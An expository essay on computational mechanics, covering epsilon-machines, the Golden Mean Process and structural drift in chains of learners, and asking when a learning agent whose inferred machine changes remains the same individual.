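# Learning Agents with Changing Epsilon-Machines: When Is It Still the Same Individual?

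## Epsilon-machines and the two machines a learning agent has

Computational mechanics is a branch of theoretical physics and information theory that measures how structured and how unpredictable a random process is. It grew out of attempts in the 1970s and 1980s to find order in turbulent fluids, as Crutchfield recounts in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017). Its central object is the epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts a process as accurately as its past allows.

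Suppose an observer records an agent's outputs on Monday and works out their epsilon-machine, which has two states. The agent spends the week learning. On Friday the observer repeats the work and finds a machine with three states and different probabilities. Something about the agent has changed, but computational mechanics has no rule for deciding whether it is still the same individual or a new one in its place. The theory does have an exact rule for when two pasts of a single process count as the same, and the rest of the theory follows from that rule.

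### From a process to its epsilon-machine

A process is a random sequence of symbols over time. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines it as a probability distribution over sequences that are infinite in both directions, so that every finite string of symbols has a probability. For an agent, the symbols may be its outputs or the signals it receives.

Cut such a sequence at the present moment. Everything before the cut is the past, everything after it the future, and each possible past gives certain probabilities to the possible futures. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to all futures, of whatever length:

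past x and past x′ share a causal state exactly when P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every future.

One can reach this division in steps. The first step groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Later steps split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states, and there may be two of them or infinitely many.

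Each new symbol extends the past, and the extended past also belongs to a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the current causal state and the new symbol together determine the next causal state, a property that later papers call unifilarity. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the transitions between them, and each transition has a symbol and a probability. Anyone who knows the current state can forget the past without predicting any worse.

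Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in David Hume's weak sense, in which one thing causes another if the second regularly follows the first. They loosen this further by allowing the effect to follow with a certain probability. A causal state is a set of pasts, not a part of the agent like a neuron or a memory chip. Two agents built from different materials have the same epsilon-machine if their outputs have the same statistics.

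Two numbers summarise an epsilon-machine, and both are defined using Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If a quantity takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

- The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states, with each state weighted by how often the process is in it. It measures the memory that optimal prediction needs.
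- The entropy rate, h, is the randomness per symbol that remains when the whole past is known. Since the causal state preserves everything in the past that bears on the future, h equals the entropy of the next symbol given the current causal state, which is how Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, write it.

### Three optimality results

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are, in three respects, the best way to sort pasts into groups.

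No grouping of pasts predicts the future better than the causal states do. For any length L, knowing the causal state leaves no more uncertainty about the next L symbols than knowing the past's group under any other grouping. This is because no grouping can contain more information about the future than the full past does, and the causal state gives the same probabilities as the full past by construction. The result assumes that the predictor uses only the past of the process, so a predictor with outside information could do better.

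They are also the smallest set of states that predicts this well. Any other set that predicts equally well cannot group pasts from two causal states together, because averaging two different forecasts leaves more uncertainty than keeping them separate. Each state in that set therefore lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts of probability zero, so the set must have an entropy of at least C. This assumes that the predictor has to cover futures of every length. If only the next L symbols matter, it can merge causal states whose forecasts differ only after that, and so use less memory.

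Finally, the causal states are unique. If a rival predicts equally well and its states have an entropy of C, its states are the causal states under other names. It may still sort some pasts differently, but only if those pasts have a total probability of zero. This theorem assumes that C is finite.

All three results apply to stationary processes (those whose statistics do not change over time) that produce symbols from a countable alphabet at discrete time steps. They also assume exact probabilities for strings of every length. An observer who watches an agent for a day has only a finite record, so any machine inferred from it is an estimate. Part of the difference between Monday's machine and Friday's could be sampling error.

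If we set that worry aside, uniqueness implies that the agent's outputs followed different processes on the two days, provided both machines are correct and no renaming of states turns one into the other. The difference can't be merely a choice of description. It could be with a kind of model that allows redundant states, since adding them doesn't change what the model predicts.

### The Golden Mean Process

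The standard small example is a process of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, give its machine two states:

- From state A, the process emits a 1 and stays in A with probability 1 − p, or emits a 0 and moves to B with probability p.
- From state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A.

The name comes from how the number of permitted strings grows with length. There are 2 of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) notes that the ratio of each count to the previous one approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

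A and B are causal states when 0 < p < 1. Every past that ends in 1 puts the process in A, where the next symbol is 0 with probability p. Every past that ends in 0 puts it in B, where the next symbol cannot be 0. An observer who knows the machine but starts watching mid-sequence therefore needs to see only one symbol to know the state.

The probabilities of the states follow from a balance. The process is in B only if it was in A one step earlier and emitted a 0, so P(B) = p · P(A). The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

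P(A) = 1/(1 + p) and P(B) = p/(1 + p).

Write H(q) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, that is, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The statistical complexity is the entropy of the two states:

C = H(1/(1 + p)).

For the entropy rate, average the uncertainty about the next symbol over the states. In A it is H(p). In B it is zero, because the next symbol is certain. Hence

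h = P(A) · H(p) + P(B) · 0 = H(p)/(1 + p).

At p = 0.5 the process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. Then C = (2/3)(0.585) + (1/3)(1.585), about 0.918 bits, and h = (2/3)(1), about 0.667 bits per symbol. Other values of p give other pairs:

| p | P(A) | C (bits) | h (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.863 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
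| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.954 | 0.607 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.998 | 0.247 |

Memory (C) and randomness (h) are separate quantities. In the table, C keeps rising as p grows, while h peaks near p = 0.38 and then falls.

In *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009), p is the probability of staying in A, so its denominators for this process are 2 − p, where this report has 1 + p. Barnett and Crutchfield give 0.918 as the entropy rate at even odds, but that is the value of C. Their own formula for h gives 0.667, which is consistent with the 0.67 in *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*.

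The machine changes shape at both ends of the range of p. When p = 0, the process never leaves A and emits only 1s, so one state is enough and C is 0. When p = 1, the process alternates strictly between 0 and 1, so it has two equally likely states and no randomness. C is then 1 bit and h is 0.

### Agents that receive inputs

An epsilon-machine describes a sequence that unfolds without input. Barnett and Crutchfield introduced the epsilon-transducer for systems that respond to inputs, as most agents do. They start from a channel, which assigns a random process of outputs to each possible input sequence. Unlike the channels in elementary information theory, theirs can have memory, so the present output may depend on inputs and outputs from long ago.

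The construction is the same as before, except that a past is now a sequence of input-output pairs. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever inputs come next. The epsilon-transducer consists of these causal states and their transitions for each input-output pair.

An agent that repeats, at each step, the symbol it received one step before shows why the difference matters. Its transducer has two states, "the last input was 0" and "the last input was 1". When its inputs are fair coin flips, its outputs are too, and their epsilon-machine has a single state and a C of zero. If the inputs then switch to the Golden Mean Process, the outputs also become the Golden Mean Process, with a C of 0.918 bits at p = 0.5. The epsilon-machine of the outputs has changed, although the agent responds to every input exactly as it did before.

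So if Monday's and Friday's machines describe only outputs, they may differ because of the agent's surroundings. To find out whether the agent itself has changed, the observer has to compare transducers, which requires knowing the inputs. Ideally, those inputs are varied enough to bring out every response.

### The model an agent holds and the machine that describes it

"The agent's epsilon-machine" can mean either the agent's model of its environment, which it uses to predict the signals it receives, or the machine that describes the agent's own behaviour, which an outside observer would use to predict the agent.

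In *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025), the epsilon-machine is the agent's model of its environment. The "cognitive agent" builds this model and uses it to interpret each new observation. The environment is stationary, the model is fixed, and the agent observes without acting. The paper also describes the agent itself as a second machine, a transducer that contains the epsilon-machine and turns a stream of observations into quantities such as the agent's momentary surprise.

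An agent's model can be wrong. Crutchfield and Jurgens consider an agent that observes the Golden Mean Process but uses the machine of another process as its model. That other process is the Even Process, in which 1s between two 0s always come in blocks of even length. Eventually the agent sees a single 1 between two 0s. Its model has no transition for this, so the agent resets the model to its start state, the state of complete ignorance. The optimality theorems are about the environment's epsilon-machine, so they apply to an agent's model only if the model is that machine.

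An agent's model can have structure that its behaviour doesn't show at all. Suppose an agent's only task is to guess the next symbol of a Golden Mean Process with p = 0.4, and it holds the correct model, which has two states and a C of 0.863 bits. The next symbol is 1 with probability 0.6 in state A and with certainty in state B. The best guess is therefore always 1, and the agent outputs only 1s. An observer who sees only these guesses can model them with a one-state machine that has no memory.

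In Crutchfield and Whalen's set-up, the two machines are the same. Each learner infers an epsilon-machine from a sample and then uses it to generate the sample for the next learner, so its model also produces its behaviour. Results about such learners therefore apply to both machines. For other agents, a finding about the model tells us about the agent only if we also have some account of how the agent acts on its model. For example, people revise their beliefs about the weather every day, and nobody thinks this makes them different people.

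### Four kinds of change

"The machine changed" can also refer to several kinds of change, some much larger than others. The Golden Mean Process illustrates some of the smaller ones.

- Movement between states. The process emits a 0 and passes from A to B. Its machine is exactly what it was. An agent that is in one state on Monday and in another on Friday has so far done nothing but run.
- New transition probabilities. The value of p goes from 0.5 to 0.4. C falls from 0.918 to 0.863 bits and h rises from 0.667 to 0.694, while the states and the arrows between them stay in place.
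- New topology. The machine gains or loses states or transitions. If p falls to 0, state B disappears. If p rises to 1, both states survive and the transition from A back to itself is lost.
- New model class. The learner gives up one computational kind of model for another, for instance finite automata for automata with a stack, a memory that can grow without limit. In Shalizi's notebook page *Computational Mechanics* (1999) this is the remedy when longer and longer stretches of data call for ever larger machines: go to the next more powerful class and start over.

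In theory, new probabilities are clearly distinct from new topology, since a transition either has a probability above zero or does not exist. They are harder to tell apart in a finite record. A Golden Mean Process with p = 0.001 emits a 0 about once in a thousand symbols, so an observer with a few hundred symbols will probably see only 1s and infer a machine with one state.

The same event can also change the agent's model in one way and its behaviour in another. Suppose p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the environment of the agent that guesses the next symbol. Once the agent learns the new value, its model has the same two states and the same arrows, with new probabilities. But 0 is now the likelier symbol in state A, so the agent guesses 0 after every 1, and 1 after every 0. Its behaviour used to need a single state and now needs two, because the guess depends on the last symbol received. A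 change of probabilities in the model has therefore changed the topology of the transducer. The model can also acquire new states that never alter a guess, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. A rule that a new topology makes a new individual must therefore specify whether it means the topology of the model or of the transducer.

### Being the same and being exactly alike

"The same" can mean exactly alike or numerically identical, which means being one and the same thing, and the Monday and Friday case requires distinguishing the two. Two copies of a book can be exactly alike and still be two books, since one can burn while the other stays on the shelf. A copy that has gained a coffee stain since Monday no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same copy. Shalizi and Crutchfield use two copies of a document to explain why a pattern should come from a process's own past, since one copy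 predicts the other almost perfectly without revealing the structure they share. An epsilon-machine captures the statistical structure that such copies could share. Two agents with the same program and training can have the same epsilon-machine and remain two agents, so having the same machine is not enough for numerical identity. Having different machines doesn't rule out numerical identity either, unless someone gives a reason why a particular difference should. Such a reason would amount to a criterion of identity, a rule for when a thing at one time and a thing at another are numerically identical. The equivalence relation in computational mechanics is not such a criterion, because it relates pasts within one process by what they imply for the future, not the agent that produced Monday's outputs to the agent that produced Friday's.

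## Describing a learner with one machine that never changes

The observer who found a two-state machine on Monday and a three-state machine on Friday has no change of machine to explain if one machine describes the agent on both days. That could be a larger machine that covers the whole week, with the agent in one part of it on Monday and in another on Friday. It could also be the machine for a coarser description of the agent, if that machine is the same on both days.

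### Why the theory assumes stationarity

Causal states group pasts by the probabilities they give to each future. This produces a single set of states only if a past gives the same probabilities whenever it occurs. Suppose a coin is fair until noon on Wednesday and lands heads nine times in ten afterwards. The same long record of fair tosses then leads to one forecast an hour before noon and a different one a minute before noon. An observer would need a separate set of causal states for each moment.

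Stationarity rules out such cases because the probabilities in a stationary process don't depend on time. It also gives each causal state a fixed probability, so C and h are single numbers.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, keep the condition on pasts and let the probabilities of the states vary. They call a process conditionally stationary if, for every past x and every time t,

P(future after t | the past at t is x) = P(future after 0 | the past at 0 is x).

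With a single fixed machine, the causal states and their transitions stay the same. Only the probability of being in each state can change, and C changes with it.

Suppose, for example, that the Golden Mean Process with p = 0.5 starts in state A. The probability of A is 1 at first, then 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, and it converges to 2/3. The entropy of the state goes from 0 to 1, 0.811, 0.954 and 0.896 bits, and converges to 0.918. The transition probabilities never change, so the machine is the same at every step.

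Conditional stationarity is a weak requirement for any process that has a beginning. Suppose the observer keeps the complete record since the first step. The record has ten symbols at step 10 and eleven at step 11, so the same record never occurs at two different times. The condition only applies when equal pasts occur at different times, so it holds automatically. Even the coin with the Wednesday switch meets it if the observer has recorded every toss and the switch comes at a set toss, because the length of the record then shows whether the switch has happened.

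### A coin that learns from its own outputs

Consider a learner that outputs 0s and 1s and grows likelier to repeat whatever it has output most. After k ones in n outputs,

P(next output is 1) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. Here the learner uses it to produce its outputs. The first output has a probability of 1/2 of being a 1. If it is a 1, the probability of another 1 rises to 2/3, and after two 1s it rises to 3/4.

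The formula contains only k and n, so pasts with the same k and n belong to the same causal state, whatever the order of their outputs. Pasts with different pairs belong to different causal states, even when they give the same probabilities for the next output. For example, the next output is a 1 with probability 1/2 at both (k, n) = (0, 0) and (1, 2), but the probability of two 1s in a row is (1/2)(2/3) = 1/3 from (0, 0) and (2/4)(3/5) = 3/10 from (1, 2). So the causal states are exactly the pairs (k, n). An output of 1 leads from (k, n) to (k + 1, n + 1), and an output of 0 leads to (k, n + 1).

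The order of outputs also makes no difference to the probability of a string. The string 110 has probability (1/2)(2/3)(1/4) = 1/12, and 101 has probability (1/2)(1/3)(2/4) = 1/12. In general, any particular string with k ones in n outputs has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such strings, so

P(k ones in n outputs) = 1/(n + 1).

At step n, all n + 1 possible values of k are equally likely, and the state carries log₂(n + 1) bits.

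| Outputs so far (n) | Possible states | Entropy of the state (bits) | Average uncertainty about the next output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.846 |
| 15 | 16 | 4 | 0.761 |
| 1023 | 1024 | 10 | 0.722 |

The last column gives the average entropy of the next output over the possible states. It falls towards 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.721 bits, as the learner settles. The memory in the third column has no such limit.

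This learner's outputs form a stationary process. Across all possible runs, the probability of a 1 is 1/2 at every step, and the probability of two 1s in a row is 1/3 at any position. The learning shows only in how the outputs of a single run depend on earlier ones. A learner can therefore satisfy the standard assumption of stationarity.

The standard theory, however, uses infinitely long pasts, which give the learner a different machine. An infinite past fixes the long-run share of 1s exactly, so each causal state corresponds to a coin with a particular bias between 0 and 1. The learner stays in the same state forever, because in this description it has already finished learning. The pairs (k, n) appear as states only when pasts begin where the learner begins.

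### The same learner as a sequence of coins

At any step the learner is a coin with a certain bias, and a coin's epsilon-machine has one state and a C of 0. The observer can therefore describe the learner as a sequence of one-state machines. If the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, the probability of a 1 starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3, 3/4, 3/5 and back to 2/3. The string has probability (1/2)(2/3)(1/4)(3/5) = 1/20, the same as in the description with pairs.

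Both descriptions give every string the same probability, so no record of outputs can be evidence for one over the other. The sequence of coins looks simpler because each machine in it has no memory. But the rule that determines the next coin needs k and n, so the memory is in that rule instead of in the machines.

We can describe the same learner as moving between the states of a fixed machine or as having a machine whose transition probabilities change. A criterion of identity that treats these two kinds of change differently would give different results for the same learner, depending on the description, unless it also specified what belongs to the state.

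Looking inside the learner may not settle this. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) separates an agent's responses from its mechanism, meaning the hidden state that drives the responses and the way that state changes. Very different mechanisms can produce the same responses. One coin learner might keep two counters, and another might store its current bias and adjust it after each output. Most people would call the counters a state and the bias a parameter, although both behave identically. A language model that picks up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay fixed raises the same question. The sequence of machines is a more natural description when there are separate learners, as when each one trains on a sample from the one before it.

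### What the larger machine counts as unchanged

Shalizi and Moore give a general argument for enlarging the state when they ask why, in thermodynamics, some sets of large-scale variables describe a system better than others. An observer starts with the variables they can observe. If the past values of these variables improve predictions beyond what the present values allow, the observer finds more variables to add. The process ends when past values no longer improve the predictions. Shalizi and Moore argue that there is a unique coarsest description at which it can end, and that the states of this description are the causal states. Pressure, volume and temperature are enough for an ideal gas near equilibrium. For the coin learner, the latest output is not enough, but k and n are.

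The enlarged machine can be very big. The coin learner has 524,800 possible states up to step 1023, although doubling its experience adds only about one bit to the entropy of the state. It also visits each state at most once in a run, because n always rises, so an observer needs many runs to estimate its probabilities or has to guess the formula. In the Golden Mean Process, by contrast, an observer can estimate p from a single run by counting what happens each time the process is in A. A learner that used only its last ten outputs could also return to its states repeatedly, and would need at most 1,024 of them.

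A more basic difficulty is that anything with a fixed law counts as unchanged. Take a lamp that fails with probability 0.001 at each step and then stays dark. Its machine has two states, "working" and "failed", and is the same before and after the failure. That seems acceptable, since a broken lamp is still the same lamp. Now suppose a caretaker follows a fixed rule to replace each failed lamp with one that flickers at a different rate. One machine again covers the whole history, although there have been several lamps. A constant machine is therefore not enough for numerical identity, because the one law that governs what happens at that spot can include replacements.

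### Coarser descriptions

The observer can also leave out whatever changes. For example, an agent might output two symbols at each step, one from a Golden Mean Process with p = 0.5 and one from an independent coin learner. An observer who records only the Golden Mean symbols finds the same two-state machine every day.

Leaving things out is harmless if they would not have improved the predictions. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, make this idea exact. They start from a detailed process X and a coarser process Z that one can compute from X. To Z's own epsilon-machine they add an "upsilon-machine", which groups the detailed pasts of X by what they imply for Z's future. They then define three ways in which Z can be self-contained:

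- Z is informationally closed if the past of X predicts Z's future no better than Z's own past does.
- Z is causally closed if its epsilon-machine and its upsilon-machine have matching states.
- Z is computationally closed if one can obtain its causal states by merging causal states of X.

Informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the current symbol of X, they also imply computational closure. The simplest example is a process that moves at random among states a, b and c. Merging a and b gives a causally closed description exactly when a and b have the same probability of leading to c. Rosas and colleagues also consider a gas whose molecules hop between two chambers. The number of molecules in one chamber is causally closed, because knowing which molecules are there doesn't help predict the number.

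Computational closure alone is weaker, as one of their counterexamples shows. A four-state system moves with equal probability to state 1 or 2 from states 1 and 3, and to state 3 or 4 from states 2 and 4. The observer sees an A in states 1 and 2, and a B in states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the letters are fair coin tosses and have a one-state machine. But anyone who knows which of the four states the system is in can predict the next letter with certainty. The description also depends on how the system starts, because if it starts in state 1, the next letter is certain to be an A.

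Causal closure still holds after such changes in the starting probabilities, so it is the more suitable requirement for a learner, whose state probabilities keep shifting. The two-symbol agent meets this requirement because the coin learner's outputs carry no information about the Golden Mean symbols. The observer therefore overlooks nothing relevant to the Golden Mean part of the agent when saying that it has stayed the same.

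*Software in the natural world* assumes stationarity and leaves other processes to future work. Its results cover the two-symbol agent if the agent's Golden Mean part starts with the long-run probabilities of A and B, but they don't cover an agent that someone retrains on a particular date.

A larger problem is that some description always stays constant. If the observer gives every symbol the same label, the resulting machine has one state and never changes, whatever the agent does or undergoes. It is also causally closed, since there is nothing left to predict. Rosas and colleagues arrange the machines of closed descriptions in a hierarchy, with the machine of X at one end and this one-state machine at the other. Shalizi and Moore mention the same trick of using a single state that contains everything, and reject it because it captures nothing important about the system. For the coin learner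 on its own, relabelling single outputs can only keep 0 and 1 apart, which preserves all the change, or merge them, which removes everything.

Excluding the one-state machine doesn't solve the problem. Rosas and colleagues give an example with a ring of n cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule never changes whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. With a random start, this parity carries one bit, out of n bits for the whole pattern. Half of all starting patterns share the same parity, so a feature can be constant and nontrivial but still far too common to pick out an individual.

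A system can also have several closed descriptions at once. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random on a network of clusters. The description that gives the walker's current cluster is causally closed, and so is the coarser one that gives only the cluster's size. If the walker crosses to another cluster of the same size, only the finer description changes. An observer can make predictions at any closed level without looking at the levels below it, but needs some other reason to choose one of the closed levels as the one that matters for identity.

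### Retraining and the agent's boundary

So far the learner has changed by its own rule. Retraining comes from outside, and its effect on the machine depends on what the observer counts as part of the agent. Suppose an agent outputs a 1 with probability 0.5 until a trainer presses a button, and 0.9 afterward.

- If the button is one of the agent's inputs, the agent has an epsilon-transducer with two states, "not yet pressed" and "pressed". The press moves the agent from one to the other, and the transducer stays the same.
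- If the observer records only the outputs and treats the press as outside interference, a fair coin has given way to a biased one. The machine has new probabilities.
- If the system includes the trainer, who presses the button once and has a probability of 0.01 of doing so at each earlier step, nothing comes from outside. One fixed machine describes the presses and outputs together, but it describes a pair and not the agent.

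*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the machines for a single interaction can differ. It defines an epsilon-transducer for the environment, which predicts observations from actions, and one for the agent, which predicts actions from observations. A third model, an epsilon-machine without inputs, predicts the whole exchange. The agent is physically the same in all three cases.

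In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action redraws the bit with a fair coin toss, and another leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. A model of the environment has to cover arbitrarily long stretches in which the agent leaves the bit unchanged. Evidence about the bit accumulates during such a stretch, much as counts do in the coin learner, so the environment's transducer has infinitely many states. But this agent always redraws the bit after leaving it unchanged once or twice. Its own transducer is finite, and the machine for the whole exchange has five states.

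Baltieri and colleagues also build a restricted model of the environment that covers only the actions that can occur in the actual exchange. Any other action leads to an extra state that marks that action as out of range. In the example, this reduces infinitely many states to six. The same construction works for the agent, with observations in place of actions.

If nobody ever presses the agent's button, the restricted model is a fair coin plus the out-of-range state, while the unrestricted transducer already contains the state "pressed". So an observer can say that retraining merely moved the agent to another state only if the model covers training signals that the agent may never have received before.

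It is also unclear what should count as a possible input. If overwriting an agent's entire program counts, then every program that would fit in its memory is one of the agent's states. Even drastic retraining could not then give it a new machine, so the agent would be unchanging by definition. If only ordinary questions and observations count, even a small correction by a trainer can give it a new machine. Computational mechanics can work with any of these boundaries, but someone has to choose one, and that choice determines whether the agent counts as having changed.

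### The fixed model in *Agentic Information Theory*

Crutchfield and Jurgens set these difficulties aside by assuming a stationary environment, a fixed model and an agent that takes no actions. They treat how the agent obtained the model as a separate matter of statistical inference and don't discuss it.

The agent's place within the model changes over time. With the Golden Mean Process, one symbol is enough to find that place, but with the Even Process the agent has to wait for a 0. If the environment is stationary and ergodic, then once the agent has found its place, quantities such as its surprise at each symbol also form a stationary and ergodic process. Ergodic means that almost every run has the same long-run statistics. The coin learner isn't ergodic, because one run may settle near 80 per cent 1s and another near 30 per cent.

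A coin also shows how much an account leaves out when it assumes a fixed model. Crutchfield and Jurgens measure the meaning of an observation as −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability of the causal state it leads to. A coin has only one causal state, so every toss has a meaning of zero for an agent that holds the correct model. An agent that doesn't know the bias could predict each toss with the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), but it would then need to keep k and n. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, its state would carry 4 bits after 15 tosses. The coin still has a C of 0, so all of this memory comes from learning.

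Both the first version of the paper by Crutchfield and Jurgens, from May 2025, and the June revision promise sequels that relax the three assumptions. The revision also defers several other subjects:

- a fuller use of epsilon-transducers;
- environments with infinitely many causal states;
- the period before the agent has caught up with its environment, when its statistics are not stationary;
- environments with a hierarchical structure, such as a system at the onset of chaos.

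The 2025 paper cites a companion work on "information machines" as in preparation, but no sequel appears to have come out. Crutchfield's group at UC Davis listed the 2025 paper but no successor among its publications in January 2026, and Crutchfield's own web page showed none in May. Baltieri and colleagues have since treated actions and transducers independently, but in their work the agent and the environment both follow fixed rules. Neither paper covers an agent that replaces its model as it observes.

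## A sequence of machines: learners trained on what the last model produced

The theory of structural drift, which Crutchfield and Whalen published in 2012, covers learners that replace their models. Each learner trains on the previous one's output, producing a series of machines, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Crutchfield and Whalen compare this to the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a phrase from one to the next and the last player announces what they heard. They ask how much of the original structure survives the chain, and when new structure appears.

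### From one machine to the next

In each generation, the current machine generates a sample of n symbols by following its transitions at random, and the next learner infers a machine from those symbols alone. The learner counts how often short strings occur, estimates what tends to follow each short past, and groups the pasts whose forecasts don't differ significantly in a statistical test. Those groups are the states of the new machine.

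Suppose M₀ is the Golden Mean Process with p = 0.5, and it generates the string 101110110111, starting in state A. State A emits nine of the twelve symbols, and three of those nine are 0s. If the learner recovers the two states, its estimate of p is 3/9, or about 0.33. M₁ is therefore a Golden Mean machine with p = 0.33, and the next learner trains on samples from M₁, not from M₀.

The simplest case is a coin. If it lands heads with probability q, the share of heads in n tosses has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/n). That share becomes the next coin's bias. The bias doesn't change on average, but nothing pulls it back towards its old value, so the errors accumulate over the generations.

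Geneticists use the same mathematics for genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. In the Wright-Fisher model, the population size is constant and each member of a new generation inherits its variant from a randomly chosen parent. Eventually every member carries the same variant. *Words as alleles* showed that Bayesian learners who pass on the frequencies of competing words also follow this model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a random walk too, in the estimated parameters of generative models trained on earlier models' output. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the loss of diversity in language models trained this way to one gene variant replacing all the others.

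Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta worked out in the 1960s how long a takeover takes on average. Crutchfield and Whalen give one formula for chains that end in all heads and another for those that end in all tails. Weighting the two by their chances, q and 1 − q, gives the average number of generations until a coin always lands the same way:

T = −2n[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

For a fair coin this is about 1.39n.

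| Sample length (n) | Standard deviation of the next bias | Average generations until the coin is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 1,386 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | about 1.39 million |

With an infinite sample, the learner would recover its teacher's machine exactly, and the series would be M₀ repeated forever. Crutchfield and Whalen stress that everything in their theory, including changes in the number of states, comes from the finite length of the samples.

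The coin learner that used the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) also learned from its own outputs, yet it settled at some bias between 0 and 1. It kept all its past outputs, so each new one moved the bias less than the one before. In structural drift, each model learns only from the latest sample, so the thousandth sample can move the bias as far as the first.

### Structural stasis

Genetic drift stops when every member of the population has the same variant, but a chain of epsilon-machines can stop changing without its output becoming all 0s or all 1s. The Alternating Process, for example, emits 0101… or 1010…, and a learner that sees a long enough sample of it will infer the same machine again. Crutchfield and Whalen therefore define a chain as being in structural stasis when its entropy rate, h, is 0.

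They argue that a chain can't leave stasis. Suppose the machine has finitely many states and h is zero. Then each state that the process keeps returning to has only one outgoing transition, because a state with two possible next symbols would add to h. The machine therefore runs round a fixed cycle. Every sample shows the same cycle, so the learner infers the same machine, and h is zero in the next generation too. A cycle of P states has a C of log₂ P bits.

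The argument holds only if the samples are long enough to reveal the cycle and there is no mutation, meaning changes that don't come from sampling. It also depends on how the learner estimates probabilities. Crutchfield and Whalen's learner gives a probability of zero to anything missing from the sample. A learner that applied (k + 1)/(n + 2) to each new sample would never give a probability of zero. After 1,000 heads in a row, its coin would still land tails once in 1,002 tosses on average, and the chain could move away again.

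*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains of learners with explicit prior beliefs. Each learner hears sentences from the previous one, updates its beliefs about which language produced them, and picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. In the long run, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals the prior probability that the learners assign to it, whatever language the first learner spoke. For a coin, if all biases are equally likely in the prior, they are equally likely in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish call a language a "sink" if every later learner keeps it once one learner has adopted it. Their convergence result fails if there are two or more sinks. Stasis is a sink in this sense, and the Golden Mean Process can reach two of them.

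### The two routes out of the Golden Mean Process

As long as the learners keep inferring the same states and transitions, only the probabilities drift. Crutchfield and Whalen call the set of epsilon-machines with a given topology an isostructural subspace. The Golden Mean machines form one such subspace, and p gives the position within it. The coins form another, called the Biased Coin subspace. A subspace jump occurs when a learner infers a different topology from its teacher's.

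From p = 0.5, a chain can drift in either direction. If p rises to 1, the chain ends as the Alternating Process. If p falls, 0s become rare, so the learner has less evidence that A and B differ. At some point the learner's test no longer separates the two states, and the learner infers a coin. The chain then jumps to the Biased Coin subspace, where it usually drifts until the coin produces only 1s, a process Crutchfield and Whalen call the Fixed Coin.

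In the simulations, the merger happens when h and C are both about 0.5 bits. The formulas for the Golden Mean Process give a p of about 0.12 at that point.

| Stage | States | Share of 0s | h (bits per symbol) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, p = 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Just before the merger, p ≈ 0.12 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Just after the merger | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stasis as the Fixed Coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
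| Stasis as the Alternating Process | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The jump takes C from half a bit to zero, but the samples hardly change. The share of 0s stays the same, and two 0s in a row, which never occur in the Golden Mean Process, now appear about twelve times per thousand symbols.

A learner is unlikely to infer the Golden Mean topology again. To do so, it would need a sample with no adjacent 0s. For a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.11, the chance of this in 1,000 symbols is about 1 in 60,000, and for a fair coin it is about 1 in 10⁹². If the coin gives 0 only once in several hundred symbols, such samples are common, but they contain too few 0s for the test to detect a second state. Crutchfield and Whalen ran 100 chains that began with a fair coin, and none gained a state.

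### Sample sizes and times to stasis

One of their chains began with a nearly fair coin and samples of 100 tosses. It reached stasis after 115 generations, close to the average of 139 expected from Kimura and Ohta's theory. For the main comparison, they used samples of 1,000 symbols and averaged 100 chains for each starting value. The coin's average times again followed the theoretical curve. Chains that began with the Golden Mean Process or the Even Process reached stasis clearly sooner than the coin at every starting value, although the paper shows these times only in plots.

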